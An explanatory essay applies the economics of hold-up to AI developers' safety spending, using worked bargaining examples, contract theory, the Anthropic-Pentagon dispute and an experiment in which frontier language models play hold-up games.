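# Underinvestment in hidden AI safety measures when terms are negotiated afterwards

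## The problem and the terms it needs

AI developers pay for much of their safety work before they know what they will earn from it. For example, a developer might be finishing a language model that a large bank wants for customer service. The developer could deliver the model as it is, or it could first pay for another round of safety training, for staff and software to monitor how the model behaves inside the company, or for better protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. The developer and the bank have not yet agreed on a price, on who will compensate customers the model misleads, or on which tasks the bank may give the model.

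The developer first decides whether to spend on safety, then negotiates with the bank, and then delivers. When the talks begin, any safety spending is a sunk cost, meaning the developer cannot get it back whatever the outcome. The bank has no reason to reimburse it, because the developer would still rather sell at any price above the cost of serving the bank than lose the deal, and that cost does not include past spending. A developer that expects this may not spend. Economists use the term hold-up for this loss of incentive to invest when the other side can bargain away part of the return afterwards. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2024) describes it with a supplier who hesitates to adopt a cheaper production method, although the gains outweigh the cost, because his clients would respond with lower offers.

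The usual remedy is a contract that fixes the terms in advance, but it helps only if the contract holds. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which a seller decides whether to adapt its equipment to one customer, with AI language models playing both parts. A renegotiable option to buy at a set price had raised investment in an earlier experiment with people, but the same option left investment at zero between the AI models. A strictly profit-maximising seller should invest nothing in this case, because a buyer who can still set the price after the investment is in the same position as a buyer with no contract. Post-deal negotiation therefore means any bargaining over price or conditions after the developer has spent money on safety, whether the parties left the terms open or one of them reopens a signed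 deal.

### Who sits on the other side

The other side may be a corporate customer like the bank, a government purchaser, or a regulator whose permission the developer needs.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example of a government purchaser reopening a deal. The Pentagon awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow the use of Claude "for all lawful purposes", as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic rejects latest Pentagon offer*. He threatened to cancel the contract otherwise and declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep exceptions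 for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It had already put significant resources into its national security business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Neither side gave way. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling was two to one, and by mid-October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The episode has the sunk cost, the reopened terms and the refusal to move, but no hidden safety measure, because the two sides disagreed over conditions of use that both could read in the draft. It is also no evidence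 that Anthropic spent less on safety as a result.

A regulator bargains over permission rather than price. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. For the developer, such a restriction works much like a lower price because it reduces what the finished model earns. But a customer gains every dollar it bargains off the price, whereas a restriction can cost the developer a great deal without giving the regulator anything of equal worth. Economic models of price bargaining therefore fit customers better than regulators.

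### What the other side can see, and what it can prove

A hidden measure is a safety measure that the buyer or regulator cannot observe. For example, a bank can try out a model before it signs a contract, but it cannot see how many people at the developer read the internal monitoring logs, or whether anyone acts on them.

An unverifiable measure is one that the other side may observe but cannot prove to a court, so no contract can depend on it. Suppose the bank's engineers spend a month with the developer's security team and become convinced that the team is thorough. If the contract promised "thorough" security, a judge would still have little basis for deciding whether the developer had kept that promise. Hidden measures are usually unverifiable too, because a buyer who cannot see a measure can seldom prove it, but many unverifiable measures are not hidden.

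Hidden spending is a case of what economists call moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines moral hazard as the incentive problem that arises when an action is costly to take and others observe it imperfectly, and distinguishes it from adverse selection, where one party starts out with private information about itself. In the developer's case, moral hazard leads to adverse selection. Once the developer has made its hidden choice to pay for the measure or skip it, it knows its own costs, while the bank can only guess at them and must base its offer on that guess.

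### Who gains from a measure

Safety measures also differ in whose accounts they improve, and the bargaining works out differently for each.

An own-cost measure lowers the developer's own expected costs, such as incident repair or liability. For example, internal monitoring can catch a coding agent about to delete a client's files, which spares the developer the cost of restoring them and paying damages. Economists call such spending a selfish investment because it benefits the investor, whatever the motive.

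A buyer-benefit measure, which economists call a cooperative investment, is one whose gain goes to the customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer relations. When a traveller asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot may give unqualified legal advice, which hurts the agency's reputation. The agencies would pay the AI provider for extra safety training. In Tsoy's main model, the provider faces no liability or loss of reputation for such accidents, so it gains from the training only through the fees it can negotiate.

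A third-party measure protects people outside the deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm but take no part in the negotiation. The report also notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Hold-up is not the main problem here, since even a developer that kept the whole return from its deal would have too little reason to pay for the measure when that return doesn't include the benefit to third parties.

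Most real measures combine the three kinds. Good protection of a model's weights protects the developer from theft of its product, the bank from disruption to its service, and strangers from criminals who would use a capable model against them. Contracts and laws can move a measure from one kind to another. If the bank's contract requires the developer to compensate customers for wrong advice, training that prevents wrong advice becomes an own-cost measure. Liability to outsiders can do the same for measures that prevent third-party harm, to the extent that victims can trace the harm and collect compensation.

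### A numerical example

Suppose the bank values the system at 1, where 1 could stand for $100 million. Serving the bank costs the developer 0.8 without an own-cost safety measure and 0.2 with it, counting computing power, support, and the expected bill for repairs and liability. The measure itself costs 0.35. Pei and Vairo's model has the same structure, with a buyer whose value is 1, a high and a low production cost, and a price for moving from the high cost to the low one.

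| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's value | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of serving the bank | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Surplus for the two sides to divide | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of the measure | 0 | 0.35 |
| Total gain | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The measure saves 0.6 and costs 0.35, so if the developer pays for it, society (here, the developer and the bank together) gains 0.25. The price they agree on moves money between them and doesn't change the total. This total excludes any protection for outsiders, which could justify a measure even if the two parties lose by it. For example, a measure that saved them 0.6 but cost 0.7 would be worth having if it also spared outsiders more than 0.1 of harm.

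Economists predict what the developer will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which neither party could do better by changing only its own plan. When one party has hidden information, the other's beliefs must also be consistent with those plans. When the parties take turns and can see each other's earlier moves, economists usually use backward induction. They solve the last step first, then work out what someone who foresees that outcome would do one step earlier.

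In the harshest case, the bank can see whether the measure is in place and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The developer will accept anything that covers its cost of serving the bank, so the bank offers about 0.2 if it sees the measure and about 0.8 if it doesn't. When deciding whether to pay for the measure, the developer can foresee that it will earn roughly nothing on the sale either way, and that paying would leave it 0.35 down. It therefore does not pay, and the 0.25 gain is lost.

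Now suppose the two sides had instead signed a binding contract beforehand at a price of 0.9. The developer would earn 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.35 with the measure and only 0.1 without it, so it would pay for the measure. The two cases differ only in when the price is set and whether it can be renegotiated. Most negotiations fall somewhere between them and leave the developer with part of the saving.

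Delay also matters because of discounting, which means that people value a payoff less the later it arrives. In Pei and Vairo's formula, a profit that arrives after *t* years is multiplied by e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the discount rate. A developer that has paid 0.35 for the measure and sells at 0.7 makes 0.5 on the sale, or 0.15 after subtracting the measure. If the talks take a year and *r* is 10 percent, the 0.5 is worth only about 0.45 at the outset, but the developer paid the full 0.35 on the first day. The profit falls to about 0.10, a third less than it would have been without the delay.

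Here, a developer underinvests in an own-cost measure if the measure costs less than it saves but the developer pays for it with a probability below 1. In equilibrium, this probability is the adoption probability, which can also be read as the share of developers in the same position who would pay. If it were 0.7 in the example, the expected loss from skipped measures would be 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and any delay in reaching agreement would add to that loss. Hold-up can therefore be serious even when developers invest something. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), which studies outside developers who build on an AI company's platform, also measures hold-up by the gap between actual and best investment and notes that investment need not fall to zero.

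### Two kinds of reputation

Economists use the word reputation for two beliefs that have little to do with each other.

A reputation for obstinacy is the other side's belief that a bargainer may be a commitment type, someone who names one price and never accepts anything worse. In Pei and Vairo's model, each party has a small chance of being a commitment type. An ordinary bargainer can then profit by imitating one, repeating the same demand until the other side gives in. Either the buyer or the seller can build this reputation and profit from it within a single negotiation.

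A developer's reputation for quality is buyers' belief, based on past sales, that its product is safe. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) treats reputation as a store of information about past actions, which gives those who bear its consequences a reason to behave well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that AI companies with better reputations for safe development will probably find it easier to attract customers and staff. It cites surveys in which most people worry about AI risks, but those surveys don't measure what customers buy.

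A developer could easily have one reputation without the other. The bank can't judge how well a developer monitors its models by how stubborn it is over price.

### How far economists have applied this to AI

Economists developed reputational bargaining, the theory of bargaining between obstinate parties, for ordinary goods. In Pei and Vairo's main example, farmers can plant a genetically modified cotton that needs less insecticide, and buyers can hardly tell it from other cotton. As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply the theory to an AI developer's safety spending.

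Tsoy's model comes closest. A provider pays for safety training, then bargains over access fees with several competing firms, and may underinvest because the fees do not fully compensate it. But the firms know the level of safety when they bargain, and the model has no commitment types or catastrophic risks. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) assume that an AI model's creator and a specialist company agree on revenue shares before either invests, so they do not negotiate afterwards. They still find that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the creator can leave the safety work to the specialist.

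Other writers have applied related ideas to different questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's misspecified goals to a contract with gaps, so they address the system's behaviour rather than its developer's budget. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* deals with commitments in bargaining between AI systems. There is also work on races between developers, such as the research UChicago News describes in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, where the pressure comes from rivals rather than a buyer.

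Applying the cotton theory to AI requires checking its conditions. Pei and Vairo say that it fits when producers know that the technology lowers their costs, buyers can hardly observe adoption, and producers don't adopt it because they fear hold-up. The second condition often holds for AI, since buyers can hardly observe much of what a developer does internally. The first is less certain, since a developer may have only a rough idea of how many incidents another round of safety training would prevent. The third is hard to verify, because a developer that skips a measure might instead be short of time or doubt that the measure works, and outsiders can't tell these motives apart.

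## Hold-up when the safety work can be seen but not enforced

Suppose the bank can see whether the developer has paid for the safety measure, and so knows whether the developer's cost of serving the bank will be 0.2 or 0.8. The measure is still unverifiable, so no contract can pay the developer for having it. Economists first worked out the theory of hold-up for this case.

### From car bodies to bargaining power

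Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian made the problem famous in 1978 with an example from the car industry, which *Asymmetric Buyer-Seller Relationships and Real Switching Options* retells. In the 1920s General Motors bought its car bodies from Fisher Body. When closed metal bodies replaced open wooden ones, Fisher needed special stamping machines, and General Motors could have pushed down the price of the bodies once Fisher had bought them. The two companies agreed on an exclusive dealing clause to reassure Fisher, and fixed prices in a long-term contract to stop Fisher from exploiting that clause. Demand for cars then grew substantially, and General Motors came to think the price too high, but the clause had given Fisher some power over it.

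Oliver Williamson turned such examples into a general argument in books published in 1975 and 1985. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, summarise his argument as saying that hold-up is common when a trading partner makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. The parties cannot write a contract for every possible future, and the investor has to spend before anyone knows which one will occur. When they negotiate later, the investor loses part of the return.

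In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave the argument a mathematical form. In their model, as Pei and Vairo describe it, everyone can see the investment and the parties always reach an efficient deal, but investment is still inefficient unless the investor has all the bargaining power. So hold-up occurs whenever the other side gets some share of what the investment adds, even if nobody breaks a promise and negotiations succeed without delay.

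### How an even split halves the return

In the harshest case, where the bank names a price and the developer can only accept or refuse, the developer keeps none of what it saves. Economists more often assume that two equally patient sides agree on the even-split price, halfway between the developer's cost and the buyer's value. This is also called the Rubinstein price, after Ariel Rubinstein, who derived it from a game in which the two sides take turns making offers. Edlin and Reichelstein analyse a negotiation of this kind and find that the parties agree at once and divide the gains almost equally.

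In the running example, the price is halfway between 0.8 and 1 without the measure, and halfway between 0.2 and 1 with it.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Even-split price | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Developer's profit on the sale | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Developer's profit after paying for the measure | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Bank's gain | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total gain | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The measure would save 0.6, but the bank would see the lower cost and the price would fall by 0.3. The developer would keep the other 0.3, which is less than the 0.35 it would have to pay, so it does not adopt the measure and the total gain stays at 0.2.

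Adopting the measure would have cost the developer a net 0.05 and earned the bank 0.3, so the bank would willingly pay 0.1 towards it. But if the bank pays in advance, the developer can keep the money and skip the measure, and no court could verify the breach. If the bank instead promises to pay once it sees the measure in place, it has no reason to keep that promise, because the developer will already have spent the money.

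The same calculation works for any split. Let *b* be the developer's bargaining share (the fraction of the surplus it gets), *s* what the measure saves, and *c* what it costs. The developer gains *bs* from the measure, so it pays for the measure only if *bs* exceeds *c*. In the example, the developer would need a share above 0.35/0.6, or about 58 percent.

With an even split, the developer skips any worthwhile measure that costs between 0.3 and 0.6. The loss is *s* − *c*, so it is largest for measures that are only slightly too expensive for the developer. It is 0.29 for a measure that costs 0.31, but only 0.01 for one that costs 0.59. The developer still takes any measure that saves three or four times its cost, so a developer that neglects a very cheap and effective fix probably has a reason other than hold-up.

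Much safety spending can be increased in small steps, such as hiring one more person to read monitoring logs or running one more week of tests. Suppose that spending *x* lowers the cost of serving the bank by *s*(*x*), and that each further dollar saves less than the one before. The two sides together do best where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, or *s*′(*x*) = 1. But the developer gets only a share *b* of the saving, so it maximises *b* · *s*(*x*) − *x* and stops where *s*′(*x*) = 1/*b*. With an even split (*b* = 1/2), it stops when the next dollar would still save two dollars.

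Suppose the saving is the square root of the spending. The best level of spending is then 0.25, which saves 0.5. A developer with share *b* spends only *b*² times the best level.

| Developer's share *b* | Its gain from the 0.35 measure | Does it buy the measure? | Its spending when it can choose any amount | Total gain from that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | No | 0.016 | 0.109 |
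| 0.5 | 0.30 | No | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.141 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At an even split, the developer spends a quarter of the best amount but still gets three quarters of the possible gain, because the first dollars do the most good. For the single measure that costs 0.35, the same split loses the whole gain of 0.25. Hold-up therefore does more damage to large, indivisible projects, such as rebuilding a data centre's security, than to work that a developer can do in small steps. The exact fractions depend on the square-root form, but the direction of the result is the same whenever returns diminish.

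Fisher's machines served one customer, whereas a developer can use the same safety training in every deal. The developer still faces hold-up if every customer bargains after the money is spent. If the measure saves 0.06 on each of ten customers instead of 0.6 on one, and each customer gets half of its 0.06, the developer again keeps 0.3. The developer does better with thousands of small customers who pay a posted price, since none of them can bargain. The argument is therefore strongest for big corporate and government contracts.

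### Contracts that protect the developer's own savings

A price agreed in advance solves the problem for an own-cost measure, as the binding price of 0.9 did in the running example. The developer earns the same revenue whether or not it adopts the measure, so it keeps the entire saving of 0.6.

Renegotiation does no harm here as long as the developer can insist on the original deal. Once the measure is in place, the bank would like to pay 0.6 instead of 0.9, but it has nothing to offer in return. The sale will happen anyway, so the developer refuses. The outcome depends on what each side can fall back on if the talks fail, and a good contract gives the developer a fallback that includes its savings.

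Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, build this fallback from a seller's option. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery, so a court only has to verify delivery. In their model, this leads to the best possible investment and trade without a specially agreed renegotiation procedure. For the bank's developer, such an option could pay 0.9 on delivery and nothing otherwise. The developer would deliver and collect 0.9 with or without the measure, so it would keep any cost savings in full.

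Who holds the option matters. Suppose instead that the bank has the right to buy at 0.9, but can let it lapse and negotiate afresh. When the bank sees that the developer's cost has fallen to 0.2, it lets the option lapse and negotiates a price of 0.6. The developer again keeps half of the saving.

A fixed price is more complicated when nobody knows how much the customer will need. Edlin and Reichelstein study a contract for a set quantity at a set price, which the parties can renegotiate once they learn the true demand. Suppose the bank's contract covers one unit of usage at 0.9, and the bank is equally likely to need half a unit or one and a half. Each unit the bank needs is worth 1 to it, and any further unit is worth nothing. Each unit costs 0.8 to supply without the measure and 0.2 with it.

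If the bank needs one and a half units, the developer keeps the full saving of 0.6 on the unit in the contract. The measure saves another 0.3 on the extra half unit, but the two sides must negotiate over that half unit, and the developer keeps only 0.15 of the saving. The developer therefore gains 0.75 from a measure that saves 0.9. Edlin and Reichelstein call the 0.15 difference a holdup tax.

If the bank needs only half a unit, the developer can still insist on delivering a whole one, so the bank has to negotiate its release. The measure lowers the developer's cost of delivering the whole unit by 0.6. It also reduces the two sides' saving from cancelling the unwanted half unit from 0.4 to 0.1, so the developer's half of that saving falls by 0.15. The developer therefore gains 0.45, although the measure saves only 0.3 on the half unit the bank needs. Edlin and Reichelstein call the extra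 0.15 a breach subsidy.

On average the tax and the subsidy cancel out, so the developer expects to gain 0.6, exactly what the measure saves on average, and it pays the 0.35. In general, the two balance at some contract quantity. If the contract sets no minimum quantity, the parties have to bargain over everything and only the tax remains. Business customers who can use as much or as little of a model as they like therefore give its developer little protection.

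The calculation above assumes that a court will order the parties to carry out the contract, a remedy called specific performance. Courts more often award expectation damages, where whoever breaks the contract pays the other side what it would have earned. Damages also work when only one side invests, but they insure the developer more when demand is low, so the contract should cover less, about 0.83 units in this example. They also require the court to estimate what the developer saved by not delivering, while specific performance only requires it to observe delivery and payment. This favours specific performance for AI services, because a developer's computing and support costs are hard to assign to one customer.

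If the bank also invests, for instance by retraining its staff to work with the model, expectation damages generally can't give both sides the right incentive to invest. Specific performance can, under a further condition on how costs and values depend on the investments. All these results assume that the bank and the developer know each other's costs and values when they renegotiate, which they don't when the safety measure is hidden.

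### Why benefits to the buyer are harder to protect

Contracts do much worse when the gain from a measure goes to the customer. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, show that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract for this kind of investment is no better than having no contract and negotiating afterwards.

A variation on the running example shows why. Suppose the measure again costs 0.35 but raises the bank's value from 1 to 1.6 instead of lowering the developer's cost. The bank values the model more because it gives customers fewer wrong answers. Serving the bank still costs 0.8. With no contract, the even-split price rises from 0.9 to 1.2, so the developer would gain 0.3, less than the measure costs, and doesn't pay for it.

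A fixed price solved the problem for an own-cost measure, but here it removes whatever incentive the developer had. The developer earns the same amount however useful its model is to the bank, so it gains nothing from the measure.

Giving the bank an option to buy the model at 1.3 can lead the developer to pay for the measure, if no other sale is possible. The bank uses the option only if the model is worth more than 1.3 to it, which is true only with the measure. The developer therefore makes 0.15 after all its costs if it pays for the measure, and sells nothing if it doesn't. Any option price between 1.15 and 1.6 would have this effect.

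Both parties will want to escape from this contract. Suppose the developer skips the measure and the bank declines to buy at 1.3. A sale at 0.9 would still give each of them 0.1, so both would prefer it to no sale. A clause forbidding renegotiation is of little use, because only the two parties could enforce it and both want to ignore it. The developer can therefore count on a profit of 0.1 without the measure. With the measure, the bank can let the option lapse and negotiate a price of 1.2, which leaves the developer only 0.05, so the developer does not pay for the measure.

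Changing the option price does not help. If the price is above 1.2, the bank lets the option lapse, and if it is below 1.2, the bank exercises the option and the developer earns even less. Here is what the developer gains from each measure under the different terms, before paying the 0.35.

| Terms | Measure that saves the developer 0.6 | Measure that is worth 0.6 to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, even split | 0.30 | 0.30 |
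| Enforceable fixed price | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bank's option, no renegotiation (at 0.9 and 1.3) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bank's option, with renegotiation | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The developer invests only when the figure is above 0.35. If the work saves the developer money, two arrangements lead to investment, and one of them, the enforceable fixed price, still works when the parties can renegotiate. If the work benefits the bank, the only arrangement that leads to investment is the one that rules out renegotiation.

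Hausch and Che's result depends on its assumptions. The working-paper version, *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1997), adds that efficient schemes exist if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* changes the assumption about what information the two sides hold and finds that contracts are generally valuable.

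Hold-up may also be avoidable when a court can verify the harm but not the safety measure, as is often the case when a chatbot tells a customer something false. If the contract makes the developer pay for such mistakes, safety training lowers the developer's own costs, so a fixed price can protect the investment in it. This works less well for harm that is hard to trace, such as customers who quietly leave after a bad experience.

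### People and AI models in the same game

The theory predicts that an option contract does nothing to encourage an investment that benefits the buyer if the parties can renegotiate it. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. A seller could spend 8 euros to adapt a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from 10 to 22 euros. The buyer could see whether the seller had done so. Adapting the product made the pair 4 euros better off in total, but without a contract, the buyer then made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Other pairs could first sign a contract with a price of 15 euros.

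*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* collects the human results and compares them with those of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in a game with the same structure. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which both parties took part and the seller invested.

| Terms | Theory | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
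| No contract | 0% | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| Fixed price | 0% | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | 0% | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |
| Binding option | 100% | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |

The theory ranks some of the terms correctly for people. The binding option produced the most investment and the fixed price the least, as expected if a fixed price removes the seller's incentive. But the theory also predicts that two in five sellers without a contract should not have invested, and that investment should be the same with no contract as with a renegotiable option. The observed difference is almost 26 percentage points. With groups this small, a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 43 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

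Fairness can explain why sellers invest without a contract, but not why the option increases investment. Many buyers would feel bad about offering almost nothing to a seller who has just spent 8 euros for their benefit, and many sellers would angrily reject such an offer. But the buyer can name any price after the investment, with or without the option. According to Hoppe and Schmitz, standard models in which people care about each other's payoffs predict the same investment in both cases.

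Hoppe and Schmitz write that their finding "might be attributed" to the contract working as a reference point, an idea that Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008. In Hart and Moore's theory, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. Once both have signed for 15 euros, an offer of 1 euro would look like cheating, and the seller could expect the buyer either to make a better offer or to pay the 15 euros.

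Other experiments give the idea some support. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, sellers who renegotiated an existing contract asked for markups 45 percent lower than those of sellers in a strategically equivalent negotiation with no prior contract. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that the effect persists when the parties can make informal agreements and revise their contract. These experiments don't show how strong the effect would be when professional negotiators with lawyers argue over millions of dollars.

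The AI models behaved as though the contract carried no such meaning. The experimenters wrote 96 business scenarios, such as adapting a water treatment unit to one aquarium's tanks, and three pairings of seller and buyer models played each scenario under every set of terms. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with a binding option and in none of the 288 with a renegotiable one. One Claude seller explained that the buyer would do better to decline the option and offer about 0, which the seller would have to accept, so adapting would only cost the seller money.

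Because no seller invested under the renegotiable option, the experimenters separately asked buyer models what they would offer for a unit that the seller had already adapted. None offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000, so the sellers' pessimism was justified. In another condition, the experimenters mentioned $15,000 as a common but non-binding price for such units, and this had no effect either.

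The instructions told the models to maximise profit, so their behaviour might only reflect that instruction. When the researchers removed it in a separate experiment, investment was still 0 percent without a contract or with a renegotiable option, and 100 percent with a binding option.

The other is that hold-up is a textbook problem, and the models might have recalled the textbook answer. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that the usual answer was wrong. In 48 games they set the price of a binding option so low that the buyer would use it even for an unadapted product. Adapting was then a waste, and no seller did it. A second variation, in which adapting would secure the sale at a loss, was a weaker test because only nine games reached the seller's decision, all with Claude as the seller. The models did respond to the payoffs they were given, but the experiment can't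 show how they reached their decisions.

The researchers also tested cases where the buyer invests, and varied who named the price. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol invested the profit-maximising amount when they could name the price, and nothing when an automated seller named it. This matches Grossman and Hart's conclusion about bargaining power. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse, and GPT-5.6 Luna often offered far more than the lowest price the seller would accept.

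The comparison between people and models is limited because the people played for real euros in a laboratory, while the models answered written prompts about hypothetical companies. Each game was played once between parties who would never meet again, so the study doesn't cover long relationships, where a renegotiable contract might regain some value. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two models, so the study doesn't show what two copies of Claude would have done. It also tested only investments that benefit the buyer and are visible to them.

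The human result is mildly encouraging for AI safety. A bank's managers may feel bound by the price they signed even when they could legally reopen it, and a developer that expects this has more reason to invest in safety. This protection could disappear if companies hand their procurement to AI models, as the experiment suggests for two models and one type of game. A company that wanted to rely on contracts between such agents would need terms that neither side can reopen.

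### Reopened terms in the AI industry

AI companies can also hold others up. In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, outside developers pay for testing, connections to other software and limits on what their AI agents may do. The platform can then raise its fees or send them fewer tasks. A developer with bargaining share *b* therefore stops investing while another dollar would still create more than a dollar of value. The gap is 1 − *b* times the part of that value that the developer could not take to another platform. The platform could promise to keep its fees fixed, but it may need to change its terms when computing costs rise or an agent turns out to be unsafe. It could instead let developers take their test results and work records to a rival, which protects their investment and leaves the platform free to change its rules. This helps only if the rival accepts the records, and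 they can be out of date or contain private data. The model is not based on data from real platforms, and its numerical results are illustrations.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the two sides renegotiated terms that both could see, and the government threatened to do more than cancel the contract. Being labelled a supply chain risk can cost a company other business, which leaves it worse off than if it had never dealt with the government. Suppose such a label would cost the developer 0.1. In an even split, each side first gets what it would have without a deal, and they share the rest equally. The threat lowers the developer's profit by 0.05 whether or not it has paid for the safety measure. The measure still earns it 0.3, so the threat doesn't weaken its incentive to invest in safety, provided that it still wants the government as a customer. A company that expects such threats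 might decide not to sell to the government at all.

The even split also fails to explain how the dispute went. It assumes that two sides who both gain from a deal will agree on one immediately, but Anthropic and the Pentagon each refused to move and ended up in court.

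## What changes when the safety work is hidden

A bank that sees the developer's cost fall can bargain for a lower price. When the safety measure is hidden, the bank can only guess whether that cost is 0.2 or 0.8.

### One final offer

Suppose the bank makes a single final offer, as in the harshest case, but cannot see whether the developer has paid for the measure. The developer accepts any price that covers its cost, so only two offers make sense. A price of 0.2 is a screening offer, which only a developer with low costs accepts. A price of 0.8 is a pooling offer, which the developer accepts whether its costs are low or high.

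The bank cannot always make the same offer. If it always offered 0.8, the developer would adopt the measure, since it would pay 0.35 for it, make 0.6 on the sale and end up 0.25 ahead. But a bank that expected the developer to adopt would offer 0.2. If the bank always offered 0.2, the developer would lose 0.35 by adopting the measure, so it would not adopt it, and the bank would have to offer 0.8 to get a deal.

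In equilibrium, each side therefore has to be unpredictable to the other, which economists call playing a mixed strategy. Let *π* be the probability that the developer adopts the measure. The pooling offer earns the bank 0.2 for certain, while the screening offer earns it 0.8 with probability *π* and nothing otherwise. The bank is willing to make either offer only if 0.8*π* = 0.2, so *π* = 0.25. If the bank makes the pooling offer with probability *q*, the measure earns the developer 0.6*q* on average and costs 0.35. The developer is indifferent between adopting it and not only if 0.6*q* = 0.35, so *q* is about 58 percent.

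Hiding the measure raises adoption from zero to 25 percent, but the total gain is still 0.2, out of a possible 0.45. The measure adds 0.25 in a quarter of cases, or 0.0625 on average. But in about 31 percent of cases, the bank offers 0.2 to a developer that has skipped the measure, and a deal worth 0.2 falls through. The average loss from these failed deals is also 0.0625, which exactly cancels the benefit. The bank expects to make 0.2 and the developer nothing, as they would if the measure were visible.

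*The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) solves the same game with the roles reversed. A buyer invests to increase how much it values a product, and the seller sets the price. The investor's profit and the total gain are again the same as when the investment is visible.

A cheaper safety measure does not raise adoption here. If a new tool cut the measure's price from 0.35 to 0.1, the bank would make the pooling offer only one time in six, adoption would stay at 25 percent, and more than 60 percent of deals would fail. A more effective measure would slightly lower adoption. If it brought the developer's cost down to 0.1 instead of 0.2, the screening offer would become more attractive to the bank, and adoption would fall to about 22 percent.

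### Why hiding protects the developer

The developer invests at all because its own decision doesn't change the offer it receives. If the bank offers 0.8, a developer that has cut its cost to 0.2 keeps the whole saving of 0.6. Economists call this profit an information rent because the developer earns it by knowing something the bank doesn't.

The protection is incomplete because the bank's beliefs are right on average. It cannot see whether a particular developer has adopted the measure, but it knows what developers in that position usually do, and it offers less if most of them adopt it. Its ignorance also leads it to make offers that some developers have to refuse.

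Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, distinguish private information that gives the investor a reason to invest from private information that only causes inefficiency afterwards. They show that controlling who learns what can remove the later inefficiency without weakening the incentive to invest.

### When the bank can keep revising its offer

A final offer is rarely the last one. If the developer refuses 0.2, the bank learns that the developer's cost must be 0.8. The bank would then gain from offering 0.8, because it would still earn 0.2.

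Gul (2001) showed in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* that hiding the investment can solve the hold-up problem. In his model, a buyer invests without the seller seeing it, and the seller makes all the offers. If the time between offers is short, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller takes all the surplus. With the developer as the buyer and the bank as the seller, the developer would almost always pay for the safety measure, even though the bank makes every offer and no contract protects the developer.

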